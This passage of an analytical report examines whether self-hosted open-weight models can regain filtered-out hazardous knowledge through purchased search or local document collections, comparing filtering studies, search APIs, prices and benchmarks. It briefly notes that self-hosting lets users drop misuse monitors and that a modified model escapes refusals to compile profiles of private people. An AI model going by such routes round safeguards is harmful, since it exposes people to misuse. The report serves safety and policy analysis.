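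This kind of filtering might also make supplied text less useful. In one version, the researchers replaced every medical token with a blank marker, so the model saw those words only where the filter missed them. The filtered models repeated medical terms from questions but almost always misused them. A model that unfamiliar with a subject might struggle to read a paper on it, even though the models in *Deep Ignorance* could read abstracts. An open-book test of token-filtered models would settle this and cost far less than training new ones.

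Rathi and Radford also point out that an advanced model would have to do a lot of visible reasoning to work through an unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect misuse. That may benefit hosted products, but it helps little with open weights, because a self-hosted user can run the model without the monitor.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the substitute subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical documents, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how much medical text each model needed in later training before it could predict biomedical papers as well as an unfiltered model could.

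| Method, at about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| DETER | 2.09 |

DETER therefore raised the amount about twentyfold over document filtering, with little loss on general text. Its lead over token filtering was smaller on medical questions, where the two had converged by the end of the further training. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even 2.09 million tokens is small, about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

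Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of further training, about 3,000 times Glarou and Jaggi's figure for document filtering, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a model could predict the wording of medical papers, which it may manage by picking up their style and common terms. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions on specific facts, and their models were nearly seven times as large. A filtered model's resistance thus depends heavily on what counts as recovery, and neither number should be treated as a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter.

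Both newer studies are about how hard it is to put knowledge back into a model's weights, but a self-hosted user with a good search tool may not need to do that.

All these methods depend on identifying the right text. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although a stricter filter could compensate with some loss of knowledge in other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls good labels at scale a critical challenge, and explores training a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject gathers in particular parameters, which the developer can then remove. A model without those parameters could presumably still read a document on the subject, so search poses the same problem.

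### When developers remove only part of the data

Developers of large open-weight models have filtered less thoroughly than these researchers did, and the effects have been smaller.

OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had about the same general ability but had learned from the full biology datasets. They trained both models not to refuse. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but its scores were in line with its general ability.

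Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, because important facts usually appear in many documents, and a model that sees half of those documents may still learn most of the facts. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether thorough filtering would work on a model of that size. This also makes gpt-oss a poor test of whether search restores missing knowledge, even though OpenAI gave it a browser, because there is no sign that it was missing much.

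Wallace and colleagues also concluded that an adversary might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. If leaving out half of that text made no difference, adding it back shouldn't either.

Moonshot published a clearer comparison in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and removed security-related material before releasing the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's own test, and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

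Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so the cuts put Kimi slightly behind a model that was already available. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's goal, which was to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, not to remove all of the model's hacking knowledge.

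The cuts also came after the model's original training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security material from an intermediate stage of training and from the later stage in which the model practises tasks. The model started from Kimi K3, so it could still build on whatever K3 had learned about security by then, and on the general coding skills that Moonshot deliberately kept.

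Moonshot's test is the closest available to a long task in which a partly filtered model is given supplied material. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent had three attempts to produce a working attack and was given the program, its source code and a short hint, which is much of what it would otherwise have to search for. Even so, the released model scored 9.5 points lower than the version without the cuts, so the supplied material didn't fully make up for the missing training.

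This result differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the abstract was enough for the filtered models to do well. The difference makes sense if Moonshot removed practice as well as facts from training. A search tool can find an article about a similar flaw, but it can't replace practice on hundreds of them. Search might still recover some of the 9.5 points, but Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how many.

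On this evidence, search should restore facts more easily than skills. If so, filtering training data would be least effective when a dangerous project depends on a few obscure facts, and more effective when it depends on practised judgement. But practised judgement is also harder to filter out, because a model can learn much of it from harmless work, as Kimi apparently did from ordinary coding.

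### Hazardous documents for trusted users

A hosted product can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter hazardous knowledge out of its model, keep the relevant documents in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. A trusted vaccine researcher would get full answers, while users without access to the database would get a model that knows little about the subject.

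Rathi and Radford propose controlling access to the model instead. The public would get a filtered version, and approved users would get a fully capable one. The provider could create the second model by teaching the filtered one the missing material afterwards, rather than training it from scratch. OpenAI already restricts access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in a similar way.

A database is easier to update and withdraw than a fully trained model, and the provider can record which documents each user's model retrieved. The fully trained model would probably be better at troubleshooting that isolated documents don't support. The open-book results are too narrow to show how much worse the database would be, which also makes it hard to judge how much search helps a self-hosted user.

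Either arrangement would fail if the product's ordinary web search could find the same documents. The provider would also have to block hazardous pages in its search tool for everyone outside the trusted group. It can do this because it controls the tool, but it would need to identify those pages as reliably as its training filter did.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over which documents people connect to it. An unapproved customer of a restricted hosted product could therefore have less access to public documents than someone running an open-weight model themselves. The hosted product would still have an advantage with private documents, such as unpublished results that a laboratory shares only with a provider's approved users, because no search tool could retrieve them.

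## Search access that self-hosted users can buy

Self-hosted users can buy live search from several companies instead of building their own index. These companies sell mainly to developers of chatbots and agents, and the business is growing fast. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that one seller, Exa, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in September 2026, up from $14 million at the end of 2025.

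### Owners, scrapers and resellers

Few companies own a large web index. Brave (2026) puts its own at 40 billion pages and counts only two others of that scale in the West, Google's and Microsoft's. Its list omits Exa, although Sutter (2026) reports in *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks* that Exa runs its own crawler and serves 100 billion pages from an independent index. Neither count is a good guide to quality, since a large index can be full of duplicates and junk.

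Other sellers scrape search engines. They send a customer's query to Google or Bing, copy the results page and sell its contents. Sacra's *Exa at $10M growing 11x YoY* puts SerpApi and Bright Data in this group. Scrapers can offer results from indexes that the owners no longer sell openly, but the owners can try to stop them.

Perplexity, best known for answering questions with cited web pages, also sells an API. On 2 October 2026, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began reselling searches from Exa, Linkup and Ceramic.ai to customers with a Cloudflare account, at each company's list price (*Introducing Web Search API*, 2026).

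### What a request returns, and its price

A basic request returns links and short extracts, like an ordinary results page. Newer services also return text from the pages, so the model doesn't have to open each one. Brave's version runs a normal search, splits the best pages into passages (including tables, code and forum posts), ranks the passages by how well they address the query, and returns as many as fit within a limit the customer sets (Brave, 2026).

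Brave's *Getting started* lists a price of $5 per 1,000 requests. Exa charges $4 or $7 for its ordinary searches and $12 for a slower one.

| Service | What one request returns | Price per 1,000 | Price of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa Lite | Up to 10 results, with text from stored copies of pages | $4 | $0.80 |
| Brave Search | Links and extracts, or ranked passages | $5 | $1.00 |
| Exa Auto | Up to 10 results, with more computing spent on ranking | $7 | $1.40 |
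| Exa Deep | Results from several searches based on one query | $12 | $2.40 |

Brave charges $5 per 1,000 searches, so 200 searches cost $1. According to Anthropic's guidance, a comparative research question takes ten or more searches, so $1 might cover up to 20 such questions. Brave also gives customers $5 of credit every month, enough for 1,000 searches, so a light user might pay nothing.

The dollar doesn't include reading further pages or running the model. Exa charges $1 per 1,000 extra pages, so 500 of them would add 50 cents. Running a very large model costs enough that anyone who can afford it can also afford the searches. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

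Self-hosted users can even buy the whole research job from Exa, which sells an agent that searches, reads and returns an answer with citations for between 1.2 cents and $1 a run at its fixed settings. Exa (2026) describes the agent as a combination of expensive and cheaper language models. The buyer then depends on models that someone else controls, which defeats part of the purpose of downloading the weights.

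### How much access has closed?

Two of the largest search indexes have become harder to buy from directly. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025 and told customers to move to Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies web data to agents on Microsoft's own cloud platform. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* puts the cost of the replacement at 40% to 483% more. Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* quotes a complaint that developers don't get the raw results. For people running a model on their own machine, the change was therefore closer to losing access than to paying more.

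Google is also phasing out its Custom Search JSON API, which lets programs query Google's index. New customers can't join. Existing customers have until 1 January 2027 to find an alternative, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. In *Custom Search JSON API returns 403 PERMISSION_DENIED on new org*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user called spine reports trying three keys across two projects and getting the same refusal each time.

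Google's suggested replacement searches up to 50 websites. Customers who need the whole web have to fill in a form and wait for a custom quote, according to heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*. Google's earlier paid service cost about $5 per 1,000 requests. A business can probably still negotiate access, but the form is an obstacle for someone who doesn't want to explain what the searches are for.

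Google also sued the scraping company SerpApi in December 2025. Google's general counsel accuses SerpApi of bypassing security measures and reselling content that Google licenses from others (DeLaine Prado, 2025, *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*).

In 2026 Google changed the links on its results pages to redirects, which hide each result's address. Rijo (2026), in *SerpApi restores direct URLs after Google goto redirect rollout*, reports that companies tracking search rankings needed 500 to 1,000 requests to recover the addresses from one five-page ranking. SerpApi was supplying direct links again by early September. *SERP Data Providers Say Google Is Throttling Goto Result Links* (Southern, 2026) reports that two months later, sellers of scraped results said Google was limiting how many redirects they could follow.

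Brave took a similar step in November. *Brave Search to encrypt result links after Google’s scraping crackdown* (Lekander, 2026) describes Brave's plan to replace direct links with encrypted ones to curb bulk scraping.

#### One co-operative's search bill

A support ticket from inference.coop, a co-operative that runs a chat service for its members, shows the effect on small users. According to the ticket, *Web search: upstream engines are blocking or cloaking results* (2026), the service had been using scraped results, and its citation links stopped working after Brave's change. Several other search engines were also blocking it. One still worked, but the co-op had no assurance that it would keep working.

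Its 53 members had made 4,449 searches in the previous 30 days. The ticket recommends paying for Brave, which would cost about $17 a month for that many searches after the free credit, or roughly 32 cents per member.

In 2025 and 2026, free access mostly became unreliable, while paid access remained available at prices that hardly matter to an individual. *Brave Search API Pricing*, a listing on Tools.us.org, still had Brave at $5 per 1,000 requests on 26 November, two weeks after the change to its links. Brave's earlier price list offered a larger free allowance, 2,000 requests a month, and a paid plan at $3 per 1,000. Exa's prices have fallen, and its $4 service is new.

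Signing up also doesn't seem to deter many people. Brave (2026) reported in April that nearly 700,000 users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had registered for Brave's API.

#### The newspapers' case against Brave

A lawsuit could still disrupt the market for paid search access. On 2 November 2026, The New York Times and three other newspapers sued Brave for copying their articles into an index that it sells to AI companies, seeking damages and an order to stop. In a test by the Times, Brave's API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one article (Rijo, 2026, *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*). Brave had not responded in court when Rijo's report appeared.

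If the newspapers win, Brave might have to remove their articles or restrict what it sells. That would hurt self-hosted users, but it might not put them further behind hosted products, because some of those also buy from Brave. *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) lists Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers named in the lawsuit. A company with its own index, such as Google, would be in a stronger position.

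### BrowseComp with purchased search

Search that self-hosted users can buy cheaply may not be as good as the search hosted products use. The usual test is BrowseComp, which OpenAI designed around facts that are hard to find but easy to check. A question might ask for the title of a conference paper, given only the possible years of publication and the universities where two of its authors studied. Checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes, but finding it could mean going through thousands of papers unless the searcher finds a clever way to narrow the search.

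In October 2026, Exa used BrowseComp and seven other tests to compare its search with services from Perplexity, Brave and Parallel. Every test used GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's hosted models, in the same software, with up to 25 rounds of searching and 10 results per search. Any difference in score should therefore come mostly from the search service.

The model scored 91.8% on BrowseComp with Exa and within 0.3 points of that with Perplexity. Exa led Perplexity by 4.8 points on ATLAS (42.0% to 37.2%) and by 5.6 points on WebCode.

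These scores come from Exa, a seller, which came first on all eight tests and had published ATLAS itself. As Sutter notes, the margins vary widely, and they were under 1.5 points on BrowseComp, DSQA and WideSearch. The BrowseComp gap may be small partly because scores there are already high, which leaves a better service little room to raise them. Still, Exa had a strong incentive to show a large lead on that test and did not find one.

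The result shows that a strong model can answer more than nine in ten of these questions with search that anyone can buy. It doesn't measure the replication shortfall, because OpenAI's own search tool wasn't one of the four services. It also doesn't show how well an open-weight model would do.

#### Open-weight models with the same tools

For that, the fairest comparison is still *LiveBrowseComp*, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro finished about 5 points behind GPT-5.4 with the same search tools.

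Newer open-weight models may be closer to the best hosted ones, or at least no further behind. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* places Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, though OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. If the gap on search tasks is similar, a self-hosted user who buys search access would trail the leading hosted products by several points, mostly because their model is weaker.

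The BrowseComp scores that developers publish for their own models can't settle this, because developers use different search tools and let their models search for different lengths of time.

### Brave's test of an open-weight model

Brave claims that good search can more than make up for a weaker model. Its chatbot, Ask Brave, combines Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the passage service that Brave sells. In November 2025, Brave compared Ask Brave with four hosted products on 1,500 real search queries, such as "does iphone collect data when off". Two Claude models judged the answers in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders to control for position.

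| Product | Average rating out of 5 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.71 | 59.87% |
| Ask Brave | 4.66 | 49.21% |
| Google AI Mode | 4.39 | 27.07% |
| ChatGPT | 4.32 | 23.87% |
| Perplexity | 4.01 | 10.51% |

When Brave repeated the test in June 2026, Ask Brave came first, 12 Elo rating points ahead of Grok. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 52% of the time, which is practically a tie.

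Brave concludes that the quality of the retrieved text matters more than the ability of the model. PPC Land's *Brave's $5 search API wins AI answer test as Perplexity finishes last* points out that this is also the commercial argument for the product Brave sells. The ranking also doesn't fit Brave's explanation very well. Google AI Mode uses Google's index but still finished well below Ask Brave. Perplexity came last by a wide margin, although its search service nearly matched Exa's on BrowseComp. Much of the difference must come from something other than the search index, perhaps the length and style of the answers or the model each company used.

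Brave also collected the hosted products' answers as an anonymous visitor. Companies often give such visitors weaker models and less computing time than paying customers, so this did not test ChatGPT or Google at their best.

A bigger limitation is that the test used everyday questions. Most people can answer an everyday question about a phone after one search, and an AI judge may prefer whichever answer is clearest. Misuse-relevant research is more likely to involve many searches and conflicting papers. Brave's result suggests that a self-hosted user can match hosted products on ordinary questions, which are much easier than BrowseComp's.

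### Perplexity and DeepSeek R1

Perplexity's Deep Research, which reportedly ran on DeepSeek R1, appeared in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. So adding search to another company's weights didn't take years of work or control over the model's original training.

Perplexity built Deep Research on its own search business, but it now sells search to outside developers too, so someone with a downloaded model can buy at least part of what made Deep Research work. The search service it sells may differ from the one in its own products, and buyers don't get the rest of the product, including the software that decides when to search again and any extra training Perplexity gave the model.

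A product's name can also be misleading in these comparisons. Deep Research was a hosted product, so a company controlled access to it and could refuse requests, but much of its ability came from weights that anyone could download.

### What hosted products may still have

#### Indexes and private data

A hosted product's search index isn't always better than those on sale. When Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, it used Brave. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, found Brave on Anthropic's list of outside data processors, then asked Claude to search for pelican facts and got ten results that exactly matched Brave's. At that time, a self-hosted user could have bought results from the same index as a leading hosted product. Brave now says it supplies most of the ten largest language models, but it doesn't name them.

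Google is the most likely exception, because it has its own index and has stopped selling it openly. But its advantage is uncertain. Scrapers still sell Google's results, though less reliably than before. Exa's *Changelog* (2026) also describes a private trial, announced in April, in which Google's business customers can have Gemini search with Exa. Google presumably wouldn't offer them a service obviously worse than its own.

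xAI's access to posts on X is harder to copy, since Grok can search material that outside crawlers may not be able to read. For research on people and groups, that could be a real advantage.

#### Licensed publishers

Some AI companies have paid for content. Sacra's *Will Bryk, CEO of Exa, on building search for AI agents* lists deals between Condé Nast and OpenAI, TIME and Perplexity, Axel Springer and Microsoft, and Reddit and Google. Bryk expects it to become harder for a single organisation to search everything, as platforms such as TikTok and X restrict access to their content.

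For biology and chemistry, magazines and newspapers probably matter little. Reddit might be more useful, because people discuss practical problems there. But scientific papers are the main source, and none of these deals is with a scientific publisher. Exa's index covers 350 million academic publications. The full text of a paper it finds may be behind a paywall, but a hosted product would have the same problem unless it had a licence.

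Buyers of search can also get some content that publishers would prefer to license. The Times's test of Brave is one example, if the newspaper's account is right. Exa also resells access to data from several specialised companies, mostly for business research.

#### Profiles of people

Search raised o3's score far more on questions about people than on questions about biology, so the market for personal information may matter more than that for papers. Exa's index has included over a billion public profiles since December 2025, and the company promotes it for sales and recruitment.

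OpenAI trained deep research to refuse requests to compile revealing profiles of private people. A self-hosted user with a modified model and a purchased index wouldn't face that refusal, at least not from the model. For this kind of task, purchased search could be more useful than hosted search even if its results were slightly worse.

#### Training with the search tool

A developer can train its model on the search tool that customers will use, and the model may learn which queries work best with it. Someone who connects a different search service loses that advantage.

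GPT-6 Luna worked well with other companies' search tools. It scored above 91% on BrowseComp with both Exa's search and Perplexity's, even though OpenAI presumably trained it with its own tools. Open-weight models may be less adaptable, but some, such as gpt-oss, were trained to use search tools before release.

#### Speed

Search speed shouldn't matter much, because a large model running on modest hardware will spend far longer reading the results and writing its answer. Brave says that nine out of ten requests to its passage service take less than 0.6 seconds. At that rate, 200 searches in a row would take about two minutes. Exa's Deep search takes 4 to 12 seconds, so 200 searches would take 40 minutes at most, and an agent can run many at once.

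### Estimating the replication shortfall

None of these tests measures the shortfall directly. Anyone with API access to a hosted model could easily do so, since OpenAI and Anthropic let developers use the built-in search or connect another service. Contract terms may discourage some researchers, though. According to *Brave Search API Pricing*, Brave doesn't allow customers to use its results to benchmark AI models.

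The available evidence suggests the shortfall is small for general web research. Selvam and Ghosh found almost no difference between three search services, though their test was too small to detect a modest one. In Exa's tests, its own service and Perplexity's differed by 0.3 to 5.6 points on the three tests with stated gaps. If a hosted search tool is about as good as the better services on sale, the shortfall should be within that range.

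SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, allows a rough comparison. Brave claims 94.1% for its service that returns finished answers, and OpenAI's o3 got 95.4% with hosted browsing. Brave's figure is an F1 score, which also accounts for how often a model declines to answer, but o3's correct and incorrect answers add up to 100%, so its F1 score would also be 95.4%. The gap is only 1.3 points, and some of it probably comes from differences between the models. Both scores may also include answers copied from pages about the test.

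A shortfall of 0 to 5 points seems a reasonable guess for a capable model with a good purchased search service. This assumes that OpenAI's and Google's search tools aren't much better than the best services on the market, and nobody has published a test of that.

The exact figure hardly matters for short biology questions, because browsing added so little to deep research's scores. It matters more for facts about people, but even with a 5-point shortfall, purchased search would recover 33 of the 38 points that browsing added for o3. The guess doesn't cover information that only one company's product can reach, such as restricted posts on X, where a purchased service might recover nothing.

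## Self-built crawlers and local document collections

Self-hosted users can avoid buying search by running a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, or by downloading a collection of documents and searching it on their own machine. Both take more work than signing up for a search API. In the best available comparison, a local collection did about as well as Google or better on exam-style science questions. But almost no individual could keep a copy of the whole web up to date.

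### Crawling the web

A crawler starts with a list of addresses, fetches those pages, and adds any new links it finds to the list. Other programs then strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates and index the remaining text. The operator has to keep refetching the pages, because that is the only reliable way to tell which have changed.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages for anyone to download, collected 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August 2026, or about 1,800 per second, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Brave's index has 40 billion pages. At Common Crawl's speed, collecting that many would take more than eight months, and the first copies would be that old by the end. An operator can visit news sites daily and rarely updated pages once a year, but first has to learn how often each page changes.

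A document collection on a narrow subject takes far less work to keep current. A crawler that fetches one page a second can revisit 10,000 pages in under three hours.

### Ready-made crawls

Users can download Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling the web themselves. The August pages take up about 93 terabytes (TB) when compressed, but the extracted text is only about 6.4 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. Users still have to clean and index the text, and it becomes outdated as the web changes.

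The number of hosts (roughly, websites) in the archive also fell by 11%, from 45.2 million in November 2025 (Common Crawl, *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) to 40.2 million the following August. Common Crawl gives no reason. More sites may be blocking crawlers, or the crawler may be visiting a different set of addresses.

Sites that block crawlers leave gaps in self-built collections. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, tried to download pages that Google had listed and often met errors, CAPTCHAs or other restrictions. When Chen and colleagues built the BrowseComp-Plus collection, they dropped 137 of 1,142 questions because at least one supporting page for each could not be fetched, although a model had made up some of those addresses.

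PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* covers an investigation by The Atlantic, which reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of paywalled articles. Common Crawl, however, says on its website that it collects only freely available content and doesn't go behind paywalls.

The Open Web Index, a European project, leaves its users with less of the work. Fourteen organisations in seven countries began it in September 2022, according to OpenWebSearch.eu's *42 months in the making*. The EU-funded project ended in February 2026, but work on the index continues. A presentation by Granitzer (2026) describes pieces of the index that users can download each day, sorted by date, language and topic. So someone interested in one subject could, in principle, download recent pages on it without running a crawler.

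OpenWebSearch.eu says it offers about one petabyte (1,000 TB) of data for research and development to people who register. The long-term target is 5 and then 10 petabytes, according to Notebookcheck's *European Open Web Index pilot grants access to almost 1 petabyte*. CERN, the physics laboratory that built key parts of the system, says the system handles about 9 million addresses an hour and that the 14-member consortium aimed to index 30% to 50% of the text-based web by the end of 2025.

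### Scientific papers in bulk

For biology and chemistry, a copy of the scientific literature is probably more useful than a copy of the web, and much of that literature is legal to download. PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, has an open-access subset with the full text of millions of articles. arXiv offers its preprints in bulk, but most are in physics, mathematics and computer science. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of hundreds of millions of works, is more useful for finding papers than for reading them. Semantic Scholar, a search service from the Allen Institute for AI, releases data about papers and the text of many open-access ones.

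This text is small compared with the web. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, assembled MassiveDS, a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Open-access papers, including arXiv's, made up 97.7 billion of them and PubMed another 6.5 billion, together about 7% of the total. PubMed is mainly a database of abstracts, which would explain its small share.

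The main gap in these collections is papers whose publishers don't allow free copying. Textbooks, lecture notes and problem sheets are also scarce, though many are online as PDFs. Lyu and colleagues tested an open-weight model on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. It scored 34.6% when given only the PDFs that Google had found, 31.9% with only web pages, and 29.9% with no search. The difference between PDFs and web pages is only about 12 answers.

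A text collection also leaves out videos, such as the ones on YouTube that participants in the 2025 laboratory trial found helpful.

### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25, the usual method, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for document length. It is fast and takes little compute, but it can miss a passage about a "heart attack" when the query is "myocardial infarction".

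Embedding search tries to match meaning. A small model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The query becomes a vector too, and the computer multiplies the two lists together position by position and adds up the results:

similarity = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

Here q is the query's vector and p is the passage's. If each vector has only two numbers, a query of (0.8, 0.6) and a passage of (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage of (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the first passage ranks higher.

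Storing all these vectors takes a lot of space. For 400 million passages with 768 one-byte values each, the calculation is:

400,000,000 × 768 × 1 byte = 307.2 billion bytes, or about 307 GB

That is roughly what the scientific papers in MassiveDS would need. At three-quarters of a word per token, their 104 billion tokens are about 78 billion words, or about 390 million passages of 200 words. The text would add about half a terabyte. Both would fit on an ordinary solid-state drive, though searching is faster when the vectors are in memory.

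Larger collections need compression. CompactDS, which Lyu and colleagues built, has 1.9 billion passages from web pages, books, papers and forums. Its vectors would take up about 5.8 TB at four bytes per value, so the researchers compressed them to 456 GB. They used the compressed vectors to find promising passages, then reranked those passages with more detailed vectors stored on disk. The whole search took less than a second on one machine. A 125 GB version lowered the average score from 55.1% to 54.1%.

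*LiteResearcher* (2026) stores one vector per page, based on the page's title and a summary, instead of one per passage. This makes its index of about 32 million pages roughly a tenth of the size it would otherwise be. A query takes 0.15 seconds.

These computers are powerful, but the largest open-weight models need more memory than any of them has. Lyu and colleagues have also published CompactDS, so someone hosting their own model wouldn't have to build it.

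### The same documents with different search methods

BrowseComp-Plus keeps the documents fixed to measure how much the search method matters. To build it, Chen and colleagues used o3 to look for web pages that supported the answers to BrowseComp questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking those pages. The researchers then added misleading pages from Google results. The finished benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

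| Model | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Every model in the table gained at least 14 points from the better search method. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents instead of having it search, it scored 93.5%. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, scored 83.3% with the documents but only 10.4% when it had to search for them, so in 2025 it was much better at reading evidence than at finding it.

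Much of the penalty for keyword search came from poor settings. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted BM25 for long documents, kept up to 1,000 results per search instead of five, and let the model page through them. GPT-5 then scored 74.6%. The original runs, which the researchers regraded with a newer model, scored 58.3% with keywords and 73.0% with embeddings. In a separate test of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, adjusting BM25 alone raised the score from 64% to 82%. They chose the settings using questions from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

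*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) has agents search the files with ordinary terminal commands instead of an index. Hsu and colleagues doubt that this would work for very large collections that keep changing.

The newest results are much higher. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to find 300 candidate passages. A second model then compared these with the query more closely and took a short extract from each of the best ten. With this system, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card, scored 87.1%. The scores aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025 because the judge was different, but a small open model with free search software now appears to do better than GPT-5 did then.

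Vuong and colleagues also added the parts of their system one at a time, using Tongyi DeepResearch, another open-weight model.

| Search available to Tongyi DeepResearch | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Embedding search | 62.6% |
| Embedding search with finer ranking and extracts | 70.8% |
| Full system, which can also reread sources and omits repeated extracts | 80.1% |

The full system had a retrieval gain of 75.5 points, and 17.5 of them came from improvements that someone could make without changing the model or the documents.

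### Collections not built for the test

BrowseComp-Plus makes local search look better than it is in one respect, because Chen and colleagues put the evidence for every question into the collection, while a self-hosted user can't be sure their own collection contains the evidence they need.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic collection, ClimbMix, which Nvidia assembled for training language models. It has 553 million documents, and its keyword index takes up 559 GB. The researchers took questions from four existing tests and kept those whose evidence they could fully verify in ClimbMix. They kept only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and more than half of those needed some revision. Their checks were strict, and their keyword searches may have missed some documents, so ClimbMix probably supports more than 80. Even so, it seems to lack at least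 one needed fact for many obscure questions. Typical gaps were a month of birth or a historical figure.

The table compares closed-book scores with scores using local search for two of the four question sets. The HotpotQA questions are simpler and require linking a few facts.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, closed-book | With search | HotpotQA, closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.5% | 85.0% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
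| Gemma 4 31B | 16.3% | 27.5% | 36.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.0% | 16.3% | 27.5% | 70.1% |

Search helped the weaker models most on the simpler questions, where they had the most to look up. On the hard questions, it helped the strongest model most, adding 32.5 points to GPT-6.1 Sol's score and about 11 to that of each small open-weight model. For difficult research, the quality of the model may therefore limit a self-hosted user more than the document collection does. However, Gemma and Qwen are far from the best open-weight models, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran each test only once.

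Better search software may matter more as a collection grows. Vuong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on an earlier set of 57 ClimbMix questions. It scored 68.4% with their system and 56.1% with OpenResearcher, an existing open-source system. Their system's lead on BrowseComp-Plus was only 3.5 points, but the 12-point lead on ClimbMix amounts to only seven more correct answers.

Gaps in a collection may also mislead a model, because a search usually returns the closest matches even when the right document is missing. A self-hosted user with an incomplete collection might therefore get worse answers than one who used the model without search.

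### Local search compared with Google

The value of a local document collection depends on the task. In 2024, Shao and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with one such collection, MassiveDS. The model improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on trivia questions but only from 36.6% to 39.4% on medical exam questions. They thought the medical questions needed more reasoning, and more biomedical literature than they had included.

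Lyu and colleagues also compared their collection with Google Search. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and allowed it one search per question.

| Source of documents | Average over five benchmarks | GPQA biology | GPQA chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 47.4% | 25.7% |
| Google Search | 51.3% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Open-access papers only | 49.4% | 52.6% | 28.4% |
| CompactDS | 55.1% | 47.4% | 29.0% |

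CompactDS did better than Google on average, though Google was ahead in chemistry. The comparison was slightly unfair to Google. The researchers filtered its results more strictly for leaked test questions, and they gave the model three passages from Google but ten shorter ones from CompactDS. With three passages, CompactDS still averaged 54.1%. Without the strict filter, Google's score on MMLU Pro, the benchmark with the widest gap, rose from 42.8% to 46.4%, still well below the 53.1% for CompactDS.

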